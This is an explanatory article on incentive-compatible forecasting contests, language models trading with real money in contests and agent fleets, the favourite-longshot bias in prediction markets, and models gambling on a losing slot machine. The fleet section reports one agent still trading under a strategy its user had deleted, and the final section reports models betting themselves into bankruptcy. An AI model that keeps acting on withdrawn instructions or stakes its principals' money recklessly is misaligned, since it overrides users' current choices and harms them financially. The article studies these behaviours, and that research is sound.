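Exaggeration may not matter much to an organizer who only wants the average forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. However, better methods of combining forecasts can take advantage of honest reports.

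### Giving the prize by lottery

The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster according to score, but organizers often prefer a single prize because it attracts attention and is easier to pay. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a single winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it picks the winner partly at random. Their own design holds a lottery. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

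1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster's report doesn't affect the others' scores, so the forecaster can raise this chance only by raising their own expected score, which is highest when they report honestly.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the difference between awarding the prize to the highest score and awarding it by lottery. An event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice correctly says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. If the highest score wins, Alice never wins with her honest forecast, but she would win half the time if she claimed certainty. In the lottery, her honest forecast gives her a 38.7% chance of winning, and Bob and Charlie have about 30.7% each. Claiming certainty would lower her chance to 30.3%.

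For contests with several independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows, but a large contest can require a great many events. With 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning each lottery, while a terrible one can have nearly a 1% chance. Frongillo and colleagues designed an alternative that needs far fewer events, but it guarantees only that forecasts will be close to honest.

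Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either design. They attribute this partly to the random choice of winner, and propose scoring each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, weighted toward those that proved accurate. This reduces the role of luck in the outcomes, and on real forecasting data it predicted later performance better than the usual scoring did. The incentives are harder to analyse, so they don't prove that honest forecasting is always the best strategy.

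A lottery could also improve a contest over money by making each investor's chance of winning the prize equal to their share of the two investors' combined final wealth. That share is one of the goals Bell and Cover's 1988 theorem covers. Under this rule, a Kelly bettor would no longer need the initial exchange. A rival who staked everything on one flip of the 60% coin would win 37.5% of the time, compared with 60% if the prize went to the larger balance.

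## Language models trading in public contests and live accounts

Language models now also compete for rank in public trading contests with real money. The best known is Alpha Arena, which the American research company Nof1 launched in October 2025. Nof1 didn't train the models on their trading results, so any attitude to risk they showed came from earlier training, the prompt or the system through which they traded.

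### Six models and one prompt

In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. They used perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and let a trader hold a position worth more than the cash behind it. The ratio of position to cash is called leverage. At 20 times leverage, $1,000 of cash supports a $20,000 position, and a price move of about 5% against the position uses up the cash. The exchange then closes the position, which traders call liquidation.

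In the setup described in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received prices, market indicators and a summary of its own account every two to three minutes. It could then open a position in one of six coins, hold, or close a position, and it chose the size and leverage. All six models had the same instructions, and their only goal was to maximize profit. Nof1 published the market data and account summaries but not the system prompt, so the exact wording of the goal is unknown.

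Nof1 included the current Sharpe ratio in the account summary to temper risky behaviour, but the ratio is little help in deciding how much to stake.

Other instructions encouraged larger bets, so they partly explain any large positions the models took. In early trials the models traded so often that fees dominated their results. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage, encouraging fewer but larger positions, and tying each position's size to the model's stated confidence.

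One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades shows how the models set their stakes. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, a position worth about $67,000. It paid $108,026 per bitcoin and set automatic exits at $106,361 and $111,000. It stood to lose about $1,030 (10% of the account) or gain about $1,840.

If the price had been drifting at random, it would have reached the upper exit first about 36% of the time, and the trade would have had no edge. Ignoring fees, a Kelly bettor would risk 10% of the account on these terms only if it put the chance at about 42%. Claude gave its confidence as 0.72. Read as a probability, that would justify risking 56% of the account, which would have required more than 20 times leverage. Either Claude was far more cautious than a Kelly bettor or its confidence score wasn't a probability, and one trade can't settle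 which. (The price reached $111,000 within 16 hours.)

### Position size and risk

Nof1 found that some differences between models persisted across its trial runs. Qwen3-Max consistently took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It also reported the highest confidence, while GPT-5 reported the lowest.

But Qwen set its exits closest to the current price, so its positions could have been much larger than another model's without putting more money at risk. If the exits work as planned, a $40,000 position with an exit 1% away risks $400, the same as a $10,000 position with an exit 4% away. The difference in size may also be partly due to reasoning settings, since Qwen was the only model for which Nof1 didn't switch on the highest one.

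Trade counts and fees also suggest that Qwen took large positions. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article about both seasons, reports 43 trades by Qwen and 238 by Gemini. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and Gemini $1,331, or about $38 and $6 per trade. Since fees grow with the value traded, Qwen's average trade was probably about seven times as large as Gemini's. Blockworks' *ai trades on hyperliquid*, written during the season, describes a point when Qwen's only position was a bet on the coin ether worth $42,720.

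Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025) lists leverage for three of the models on 31 October: 16.7 for Qwen, 12.9 for DeepSeek v3.1 and 12.3 for Claude. These numbers are hard to interpret without position sizes. Claude's bitcoin trade had a leverage of 20, but the position was worth only 6.5 times the account's value because Claude put up about a third of its money as collateral.

### Final balances and luck

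Nof1's post predates the end of the season, and press reports give different final balances. The first column below is calculated from the profits and losses reported by Protos. The second comes from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025), which attributes its figures to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

| Model | Protos | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
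| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The Protos figures are probably more accurate. They match the percentage returns in Sina, and ForkLog itself notes that the contest's website showed worse results than the founder reported. By either set of figures, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their money.

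The model with the largest positions won, and GPT-5, which took much smaller ones, lost the most, so the ranking does not measure how cautious the models were. Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money by 27 October, then lost most or nearly all of the gain in a week. If the contest had ended on 27 October, leveraged trading would have looked very successful.

In *Zero alpha*, the blogger Magnus Ross (2025) tested whether those mid-season profits required skill. He simulated a trader that bought and sold the same six coins at random, with similar leverage and trading frequency. It did as well as the best model in about 10% of runs, so at least one of six independent random traders would have matched that model about 47% of the time. The market turned after mid-season, and the final results were even weaker evidence of skill.

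Other contests have had similar results. According to Sina, a tracker called Flat Circle followed 11 live trading competitions for AI models, and the median model made money in only two of them.

### Season 1.5 and the cautious prompt

The next season began on 20 November 2025 and tested prompts as well as models. Eight models traded contracts that followed US technology shares and the Nasdaq-100 index. Each had four separate $10,000 accounts, one in each of four modes. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) lists them:

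- New Baseline, with news, memory and the ability to revise its own approach
- Monk Mode, which stressed preserving capital
- Situational Awareness, which showed each model its rank and its competitors' results
- Max Leverage, which required high leverage on every trade

Sina, by contrast, describes Max Leverage as a mode that lifted the limit on leverage. The most specific account is in *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, by Zhixian Lu, a school student who cites Nof1's own description of the contest. Lu says that this mode forced leverage of 20 on the index and 10 on individual shares, so the leverage in those accounts came from the rules.

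Lu also collected account data for seven of the models in two of the modes. The data extend past 3 December, the official end of the season, because trading in the accounts continued.

| Model | Baseline profit | Monk profit | Baseline leverage | Monk leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | $48 | $366 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
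| DeepSeek v3.1 | −$5,053 | $730 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

All seven models did better in Monk Mode. The average loss was about $700, compared with $4,100 in the baseline, although average leverage fell only from 8.8 to 8.1. Lower fees explain about $570 of the difference. The rest could come from smaller positions, better-timed exits or luck. Because the models traded the same few shares during the same weeks, their results are not independent tests. Even so, Claude's two accounts ended $3,500 apart, many times the difference between Claude and GPT-5.1 in Monk Mode. Someone who saw only one of Claude's accounts could easily have mistaken the effect of the prompt for a trait of the model.

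### Did seeing their rank change what the models risked?

In the first season the models saw only their own accounts, so a rival's lead couldn't have influenced them. Situational Awareness mode let them see when a rival was ahead. Tournament theory predicts that traders with little chance of winning will gamble to catch up.

The published results can't show whether they did. Grok 4.20 made the largest gain. Sina says it earned 34.59% in this mode and 12.11% across its four accounts, so about 70% of its total profit came from one account. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*, relying on a post on X, puts the overall gain at 10% to 12% and reports that no other model made a profit across its accounts. Only six of the 32 accounts made money.

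Grok made 158 trades in Situational Awareness mode, while Qwen made 1,418. These counts don't show which model took more risk, since a trader can make a few large bets or many small ones. Sina adds that Grok may have traded so little in response to its rank or simply to the market. Measuring the leaderboard's effect on risk would require the size of each model's positions with and without it.

Another problem is that the Situational Awareness prompt, according to Lu, told the models to aim for first place instead of long-term growth. A model that took more risk in this mode might have been responding to the new goal rather than to seeing its rank. Kirchler and colleagues could separate these effects in finance professionals because they showed some participants a ranking without tying their pay to it.

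No published experiment seems to do the same for language-model traders, with the goal and everything else held fixed. The closest is *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played a game about companies racing to develop AI. In each round, they chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100. However, the more often the winner had moved unsafely, the more likely it was to lose everything it had earned, up to a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

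The seven models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. In races with three to five players, the link between rank and unsafe moves also changed with the persona assigned in the prompt. But Pham and colleagues did not assign rank at random. A model that always chose the unsafe move would often be in front, so leaders could appear to take more risks even if no model paid attention to rank. The rules also penalize only the winner, so a player who expects to finish behind has a good reason to move unsafely. And some models that could recite the rules had trouble tracking the state of the race, so they may not have known their rank.

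A cleaner test would show copies of the same trading agent invented leaderboards that randomly rank them first, in the middle or last, while telling every copy to maximize its own profit. Any difference in the size of their bets would then come from the rank shown.

### Thousands of accounts, almost one model

Alpha Arena varied the model while keeping the prompt the same within each mode. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite, with a much larger record. It covers two fleets of agents that the researchers' company, DX Research Group, operated between February and August 2026. Users configured the agents with five sliders, including ones for risk tolerance and trading frequency, and could add a strategy in their own words.

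The first fleet had 3,505 accounts, all running on the same Qwen model. They traded real money in 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies that began as jokes) for 21 days. The median account ended with about 49% of its starting value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. On 1 March, 1,544 accounts bought the same coin within an hour. Spreading money across so many accounts would have given an owner of the whole fleet little protection.

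The second fleet had 500 to 599 agents over its lifetime and traded perpetual futures starting in June. Most of the agents used simulated money at live prices, and nearly all the active ones ran on a newer Qwen model. This fleet also lost money. In one four-day comparison, it closed 41% of its trades at a profit, compared with 50% for ordinary traders on the same exchange.

In the second fleet, each step up on the risk slider added 0.425 to an agent's leverage, or 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. When a user specified a leverage in the written strategy, the agent mostly followed it. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. Almost all the agents used the same model, so most of those differences must have come from how users set them up.

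The agents did not adjust leverage to volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the coin had been in the previous day. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in every group. The median position was also larger in the most volatile group, at $5,000 compared with $3,500 in the calmest, so a typical hourly price move changed its value by about $88 instead of $11. The share of positions that ended in liquidation was 4.3% in the most volatile group and 0.7% in the calmest.

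No fixed attitude to risk explains this pattern well, so the constant leverage of 5 looks more like a default than a judgment about risk. If volatility rises 5.7-fold and the expected gain per dollar stays the same, an agent with constant relative risk aversion should shrink its position about 32-fold, because its best position is inversely proportional to the square of volatility. If the expected gain rises in proportion to volatility, the agent should still shrink its position 5.7-fold. A risk-neutral agent with an edge would use all the leverage it could get, and one without an edge would not trade, to avoid the fees.

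Liquidations were just as closely tied to configuration. Agents that followed a momentum strategy (buying what has been rising) and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held about 11% of all positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations, or 62%. Roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of all others.

Neither setting alone seems to explain the liquidations. The 411 momentum positions at lower frequency settings had none, whereas an 18% rate would have produced about 74. The risk slider doesn't define the dangerous group, so a user could have set it low and still chosen a very risky combination. However, users picked their own settings, and those who wanted the fastest momentum trading may also have asked for more leverage or bolder trades. The record therefore can't establish how moving the slider would affect a given agent.

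To make agents consider the danger, the developers tried requiring them to state how far the price was from liquidation before they opened a position. Agents did so 45% of the time and chose the same position sizes anyway. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those without one. Barton and colleagues take this as a sign that agents state the distance when they already intend an aggressive trade.

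An automatic rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain worked better. When Barton and colleagues recalculated the trades with this rule, the average result improved by 0.39% per position. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding the worst losses. The rule didn't make the fleet profitable, but it reduced the risk without changing the model.

### Attributing risk to a model

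Barton and colleagues also compared three of the models directly by replaying 416 recorded trading situations with them. They scored each choice by how far its result fell short of the best one available. The average shortfall was between 2.63% and 2.64% for all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is evidence that the models were about equally good at choosing trades. But two models can pick trades of the same quality and stake very different amounts on them, so the replay doesn't contradict Nof1's finding that Qwen took larger positions than its competitors.

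The models differed in consistency. Barton and colleagues gave them each situation three times and required them to take a position. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of situations, while two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. A single trade by either Qwen model is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if asked again.

Qwen's leverage was very different in Alpha Arena and in the fleets. In late October, its leverage in Alpha Arena was 16.7, under a prompt with instructions to take large positions. The median leverage in the second fleet, where users chose the settings, was 5. The model versions and markets also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's risk-taking in one trading system is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Nof1 likewise found that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt could alter how its models traded.

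Instructions that a user has deleted can still affect an agent's trades. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and was still citing it three weeks later. An observer who compared its trades with its current instructions would have attributed the user's earlier choice to the model.

Researchers would need to run several models under several prompts and leverage settings, and repeat every combination many times, to isolate the model's contribution. Barton and colleagues found that identical prompt templates could produce results about $3,500 apart, and that shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn an $88 loss into a $21 gain. Alpha Arena's official results come from one account per model in the first season and one per model in each mode of the second.

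## Longshots in prediction markets and the agents that buy them

On a prediction market, an agent can take on more or less risk by choosing which contract to buy. Each contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders read its price as a probability. A longshot that costs 5 cents usually ends up worthless, but it pays 20 times the stake if it wins. A favourite that costs 95 cents usually wins, for a profit of about 5%. If prices matched the true chances, both would break even on average before fees. On many betting markets, longshots have lower average returns than favourites, which is called the favourite-longshot bias.

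### What cheap contracts return on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, measured the bias on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. They collected prices for 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, from inflation figures to the Oscars, between 2021 and April 2025. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day. For each contract they took the last price and, where possible, the price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting both the Yes and No sides of each trade gave them 313,972 prices.

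The prices were fairly good forecasts, and they improved as the end of trading approached. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. An error of a few cents changes the buyer's percentage return far more when the price is low. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average, while the buyers of No at 95 cents in the same trades gain about 2%.

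The average contract in the study returned −20% before fees, even though a trade only moves money between its two sides. This is because the average gives equal weight to a 5-cent purchase and a 95-cent purchase, so the large percentage loss on the first outweighs the small percentage gain on the second.

Bürgi and colleagues could also see who posted each price and who accepted it. Kalshi calls the first trader the maker and the second the taker. Makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%. Takers bought more than half of the contracts at 10 cents or less, and only takers paid fees at the time. The fee added about 6.7% to the cost of a 5-cent contract but only 0.35% to the cost of a 95-cent one. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

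To explain these results, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which no trader enjoys risk and each stakes a standard amount on whichever bet has the highest expected profit. Traders disagree about the chances, and their average belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability toward 50%. Those with the most extreme beliefs accept the available price immediately (takers), while others post a better price and wait (makers), so takers overpay more. Disagreement alone didn't fit the data, because when the average belief was correct, the model predicted that makers would profit at every price, and most of all on cheap contracts.

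Bürgi and colleagues describe the required misjudgment as small. It is small in percentage points, but it means the average trader sees a 5% chance as a 9% chance.

### Love of risk or misjudged chances

Economists knew this bias from horse racing long before Kalshi existed, and they disagreed about its cause. Someone who buys the 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time may wrongly believe that the chance is 5%, or may know that it is 3% and like risk enough to pay extra. A buyer who values a payout at its 1.17th power, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of −0.17, would find this contract worth almost exactly its price. Economists can't tell from simple bets which kind of buyer is in the market.

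In *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (2010), Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers tested whether bettors back longshots because they love risk or because they misjudge chances. They fitted both theories to simple bets on American horse races, then compared the theories' predictions for compound bets, such as naming the first and second horses in the right order. The predictions can differ because a risk lover cares only about the final payout and the overall chance of getting it, while a bettor who misjudges chances may misjudge each step separately.

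Under the Kalshi formula, love of risk and misjudged chances can lead to different prices for compound bets. A bet on one event with a 9% chance wins as often as a bet that two independent events, each with a 30% chance, will both happen, so a risk lover would pay the same for either. A bettor whose estimates lie 9% of the way from the true chance to 50% would put the single event at 12.7%, but each of the paired events at 31.8% and so the pair at 10.1%. Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudged chances explained the prices of compound bets better than a love of risk did.

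### Why an agent with no taste for risk buys longshots

A risk-neutral agent whose forecasts are right on average can still end up with longshots if individual forecasts contain some error and it chooses the bet that looks best. In the table below, both contracts are fairly priced, and the agent overestimates each contract's chance of paying out by three percentage points.

| | 5-cent contract | 50-cent contract |
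|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimate | 8% | 53% |
| Apparent profit per dollar | 60% | 6% |
| Kelly stake on that estimate | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| Growth the agent expects | 0.81% | 0.18% |
| Growth it actually gets | −0.70% | −0.18% |

A risk-neutral agent with limited money ranks bets by expected profit per dollar, so it buys the longshot. An agent that maximizes log wealth puts nearly twice as much on the 50-cent contract as on the longshot. The smaller stake limits its losses on the longshot, but if it could place only one of the two bets, it would still choose the longshot, because it expects more growth from it. Even with about half the stake, the mistake about the longshot reduces growth about four times as much as the mistake about the 50-cent contract.

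Underestimates don't balance this out. If the agent puts the 5-cent contract at 2%, it can buy No for 95 cents, but the apparent return is only 3%. Suppose the agent is choosing among five fairly priced contracts at 5 cents and five at 50 cents, and each estimate is equally likely to be three points too high or too low. The agent will buy a longshot unless it underestimates all five, so it buys one 97% of the time even though its estimates are unbiased.

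When people pick the best-looking of several options, they tend to pick one whose value they have overestimated, so the result is usually disappointing. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse with more options, because a longer list contains larger errors. Traders on Kalshi have many chances to make this mistake, since about a third of the prices in the study were 10 cents or less.

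Forecasters may well make smaller errors about rare events than about events with even odds, which would weaken the tilt toward longshots. But the longshot would still look better than the 50-cent contract unless forecasters overestimated its probability by at most 0.3 percentage points instead of three.

The agent's natural remedy is to treat a large disagreement with the market as a possible mistake and move its estimate toward the price. Moving both estimates halfway to the price gives apparent profits of 30% and 3%. The agent then stakes less, but it still ranks the longshot first. To change the ranking, it has to trust its estimates of small chances less than its other estimates. The Kalshi results would justify the further assumption that a 5-cent contract wins less than 5% of the time.

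The rule that turns forecasts into trades can therefore matter as much as the forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) tested this by replaying prediction markets with the same forecaster throughout. Explicit rules for choosing bets, sizing them and controlling risk improved the results materially, although the sample was modest. (An agent judged by rank can have a separate reason to buy longshots.)

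### What language models buy

Language models make mistakes about unlikely outcomes. In the football-betting benchmark KellyBench, for example, 22 of 25 runs included errors involving longshots and draws. It is harder to tell whether models seek out longshots, because many prediction-market tests leave part of the trading decision to a fixed rule.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models only state probabilities. The benchmark then bets $1 on whichever side of each contract has the higher expected return according to the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues show that this rule is the best one for a risk-neutral bettor. They also derive the rule for log wealth, which divides the dollar between Yes and No in proportion to their estimated probabilities. If a model estimates 8% on a 5-cent contract, the benchmark's rule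 puts the whole dollar on Yes, while the log-wealth rule puts 8 cents on Yes and 92 cents on No. Because a Yes and a No together always pay $1, most of the log-wealth bet cancels out, leaving a net bet of 3.2 cents on Yes, which is the Kelly stake.

Across 1,367 Kalshi events that ended before 11 October 2025, every model lost money under this rule. GPT-5 had the most accurate forecasts and got back 94 cents per dollar. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest return, 98 cents. Yang and colleagues report that models earned little or nothing on most events and very large returns on a few.

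Those few wins seem to have had a large effect on the rankings. GPT-4o came second on returns, although 14 other models forecast more accurately. The five models with the highest returns also had confidence intervals more than twice as wide as GPT-5's, as one would expect if a few longshots had raised their averages. (Claude Opus 4.1's interval may have been wide simply because it made fewer forecasts.) Other models had equally wide intervals but ordinary returns, so relying on rare wins didn't reliably lead to high returns.

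The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a winning longshot bet. The model o3-mini gave the football club Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning when the market price was 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake, enough to cover eight complete losses of the same size. Even so, o3-mini got back only about 90 cents per dollar overall in Yang's results.

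### Profits that depend on a few wins

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models on Polymarket contracts from February 2026. Each model chose which contracts to buy and stated its confidence, and the benchmark staked $10 multiplied by that confidence. It ignored trades with confidence below 0.6, so stakes ranged only from $6 to $10 and the models had little room to show caution by betting less. They could still choose long or short odds, or skip an event.

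Only two models made a profit. MiMo-V2-Flash earned 17.6% and Gemini-3-Flash 6.2%. Cheng and colleagues also report each model's Sharpe ratio per trade, along with its return when all trades have the same budget. Dividing the return by the ratio gives a rough estimate of how much results varied from one trade to the next:

| Model | Correct predictions | Return with equal budgets | Approximate standard deviation per trade |
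|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62% | 11.1% | 560% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75% | 4.1% | 410% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | −15.3% | 510% |
| Trinity-Large | 43% | −12.4% | 620% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 43% | −26.1% | 120% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 59% | −15.9% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | −19.4% | 90% |

The published ratios are rounded, so the last column is imprecise, especially for Gemini, but the gap between the two groups is far too large to come from rounding. An even-money bet has a standard deviation of 100%. A model making identical bets would have to buy contracts at about 3 cents to reach 560%, and it would lose nearly all of them. MiMo was right 62% of the time, so most of its variation must have come from a few wins at very long odds.

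Each model made about 5,000 predictions. If these were equal bets, four wins that each earned 200 times the stake would by themselves produce a standard deviation of about 560%. They would also earn 800 stakes, more than MiMo's entire profit of about 555. With that much variation, chance alone would typically move the average return by about eight percentage points, so MiMo's 11% profit could easily be luck. DeepSeek and Trinity had similarly variable results and lost money.

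The profits would also have been hard to repeat with larger stakes. Cheng and colleagues simulated each purchase using the offers actually on the market. As the maximum stake rose from $10 to $1,000, the models used up the cheapest offers and paid higher prices, which greatly reduced both models' returns.

### Trading with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026. The models were told to maximize profit and could put at most 15% of their account into any one market. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% to 30.8%.

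Zhang and colleagues consider a correct purchase at 20 cents much better evidence of skill than one at 99 cents, because the lower price implied that the outcome was unlikely. This makes sense for a long record of purchases, but a buyer with no skill still wins one time in five on fairly priced 20-cent contracts.

The largest gains and losses indirectly show what the models bought. Someone who spends $100 on 5-cent contracts can lose $100 or gain $1,900, so a longshot buyer's biggest win should be much larger than its biggest loss. GPT-5.2's biggest win was $162 and its biggest loss was $124. GLM-4.7 never gained more than $18 on a contract it held to the end, but it lost as much as $368. Neither record looks like that of a trader who relied on longshots, although an unlucky longshot buyer would also have no big wins.

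The same models traded for a month on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for bets. GLM-4.7 won 10.5% of the positions it held to the end, yet its account fell by only 0.09%. A buyer of fairly priced 10-cent contracts would have a similar record, but gains on positions the model sold early could also have offset its losses.

An agent can lose more than a random trader without choosing worse bets, as a small replay test in *PredictionMarketBench* shows. Arora and Malpani (2026) gave the small model GPT-4.1-nano $1,000 for each of four past Kalshi events and told it to maximize profit, but also to be conservative and trade only with a clear edge. The model lost 2.77% of its money, while an agent that traded at random lost 0.13%. However, the model traded 2,077 contracts and the random agent traded 83. The model lost about 5.3 cents per contract and the random agent about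 6.2, so most of the difference in total losses came from how much the model traded.

In an undergraduate thesis, Agha (2026) found evidence that large disagreements with the market can be worth acting on. About 3,000 agents that shared one language model made 113,346 simulated trades on Polymarket. Their profit rose by about $24.50 per trade for every ten percentage points of difference between their estimate and the market price, which would not have happened if the largest differences had all been errors. However, the simulation assumed that every order would find a seller, but real orders sometimes don't. In a parallel test with real money, 65 accounts had realized losses of 7.2% of their deposits, mostly because a programming fault placed aggressive bets when the model had given no estimate.

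### How shared errors move a market

Prediction market contracts depend on unrelated events, which Agha argues makes these markets easy to diversify, but a model can make the same kind of mistake about every event. An agent that buys a thousand different 5-cent contracts, each with a true chance of 3%, will lose about 40% of its money, and diversifying makes that loss more certain.

The same problem arises when many agents use similar models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small Llama model trade in a simulated market on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

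N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4, and no number of copies could be worth more than 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy on its own. Between different model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2.

Part of the similarity comes from training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give answers that people or other models prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 68% to 78% and the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75, so better individual forecasters can make a less diverse crowd.

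Suppose 100 agents estimate the chance of an event that has a 5% chance of happening, each with a typical error of three percentage points. If they all bet to maximize log wealth and their beliefs are spread evenly around the average, the market price settles at their average belief. That average would typically be off by 0.3 points if their errors were independent, but by 2.5 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.70. In the correlated case, the contract might easily trade at 7.5 cents, and its buyers would lose a third of their money on average.

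Shared errors of this kind could push a longshot's price down as easily as up, but they favor longshots when agents also rank bets by apparent return. If errors are independent, agents can trade with one another, because some think a given longshot is too cheap and others think it is too expensive. Agents with shared errors all want to buy the same overestimated longshots, so the sellers must come from outside the group. These agents have little reason to bet against the longshots they underestimate, because buying No at 95 cents looks much less profitable. Prices therefore rise on some longshots without falling on others.

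A shared bias in one direction would have a more direct effect. Yang and colleagues asked five models for the chance of No as well as Yes and combined the two answers. This improved calibration in four of them, which suggests that models tend to overestimate Yes. When 20 candidates compete for one prize, the average fair price of a Yes contract is 5 cents, so an agent that leans toward Yes will mostly buy longshots, and adding more agents with the same bias wouldn't cancel it.

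The correlation of 0.70 may be too high for real markets. Begin and colleagues used questions about common misconceptions, which models probably get wrong together, and scored answers as right or wrong instead of measuring errors in probabilities. Yang and colleagues found that different models often gave quite different forecasts of real events from the same information, although the forecasts from versions of GPT-5 were similar. But people who trade for themselves may also ask a model first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that a crowd of independent people could in effect shrink to the three to five major models they consult.

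Other traders can profit by selling overpriced longshots, but the incentive is weak. If a contract with a 5% chance trades at 8 cents, someone who buys No pays 92 cents for an average profit of 3 cents and loses the full 92 cents one time in twenty. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the overpricing persists partly because of this risk, the small sums traded in most Kalshi markets, and a lack of awareness of the bias. A large group of agents with the same error could therefore keep a longshot overpriced for some time before other traders bet enough against it to correct the price.

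## Language models at a losing slot machine

Bets in a casino game with stated odds reveal more about a player's attitude to risk than purchases of overpriced longshots do, because someone who buys a longshot may have misjudged its chances. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 per game to play a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30% of the time. Each dollar staked therefore returns 90 cents on average. A game ended when the model quit or went broke. The study did not train the models on their winnings, so it tests the effects of instructions and choices.

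An agent that maximizes expected profit should quit at once, and so should any risk-averse agent. A risk-seeking agent might play, and one whose utility is wealth to the power of 1.1 (a relative risk aversion of −0.1) would find the machine just worth playing. But it would stake everything, because its utility curve steepens as wealth rises, which makes the best stake either nothing or the whole bankroll. No constant level of relative risk aversion leads to a long series of small bets on this machine.

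### Fixed bets and chosen bets

Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed $10 bet and 1,600 in which it chose bets from $5 to $100. Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt with five optional additions: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximize reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the payout, and the chance of winning. The last column below is calculated from each model's bankruptcy rate and average loss.

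| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average chosen bet | Spins per game, chosen bets | Average final balance if not bankrupt, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20 | 28.5 | $146 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $45 | 3.9 | $141 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $24 | 5.5 | $113 |
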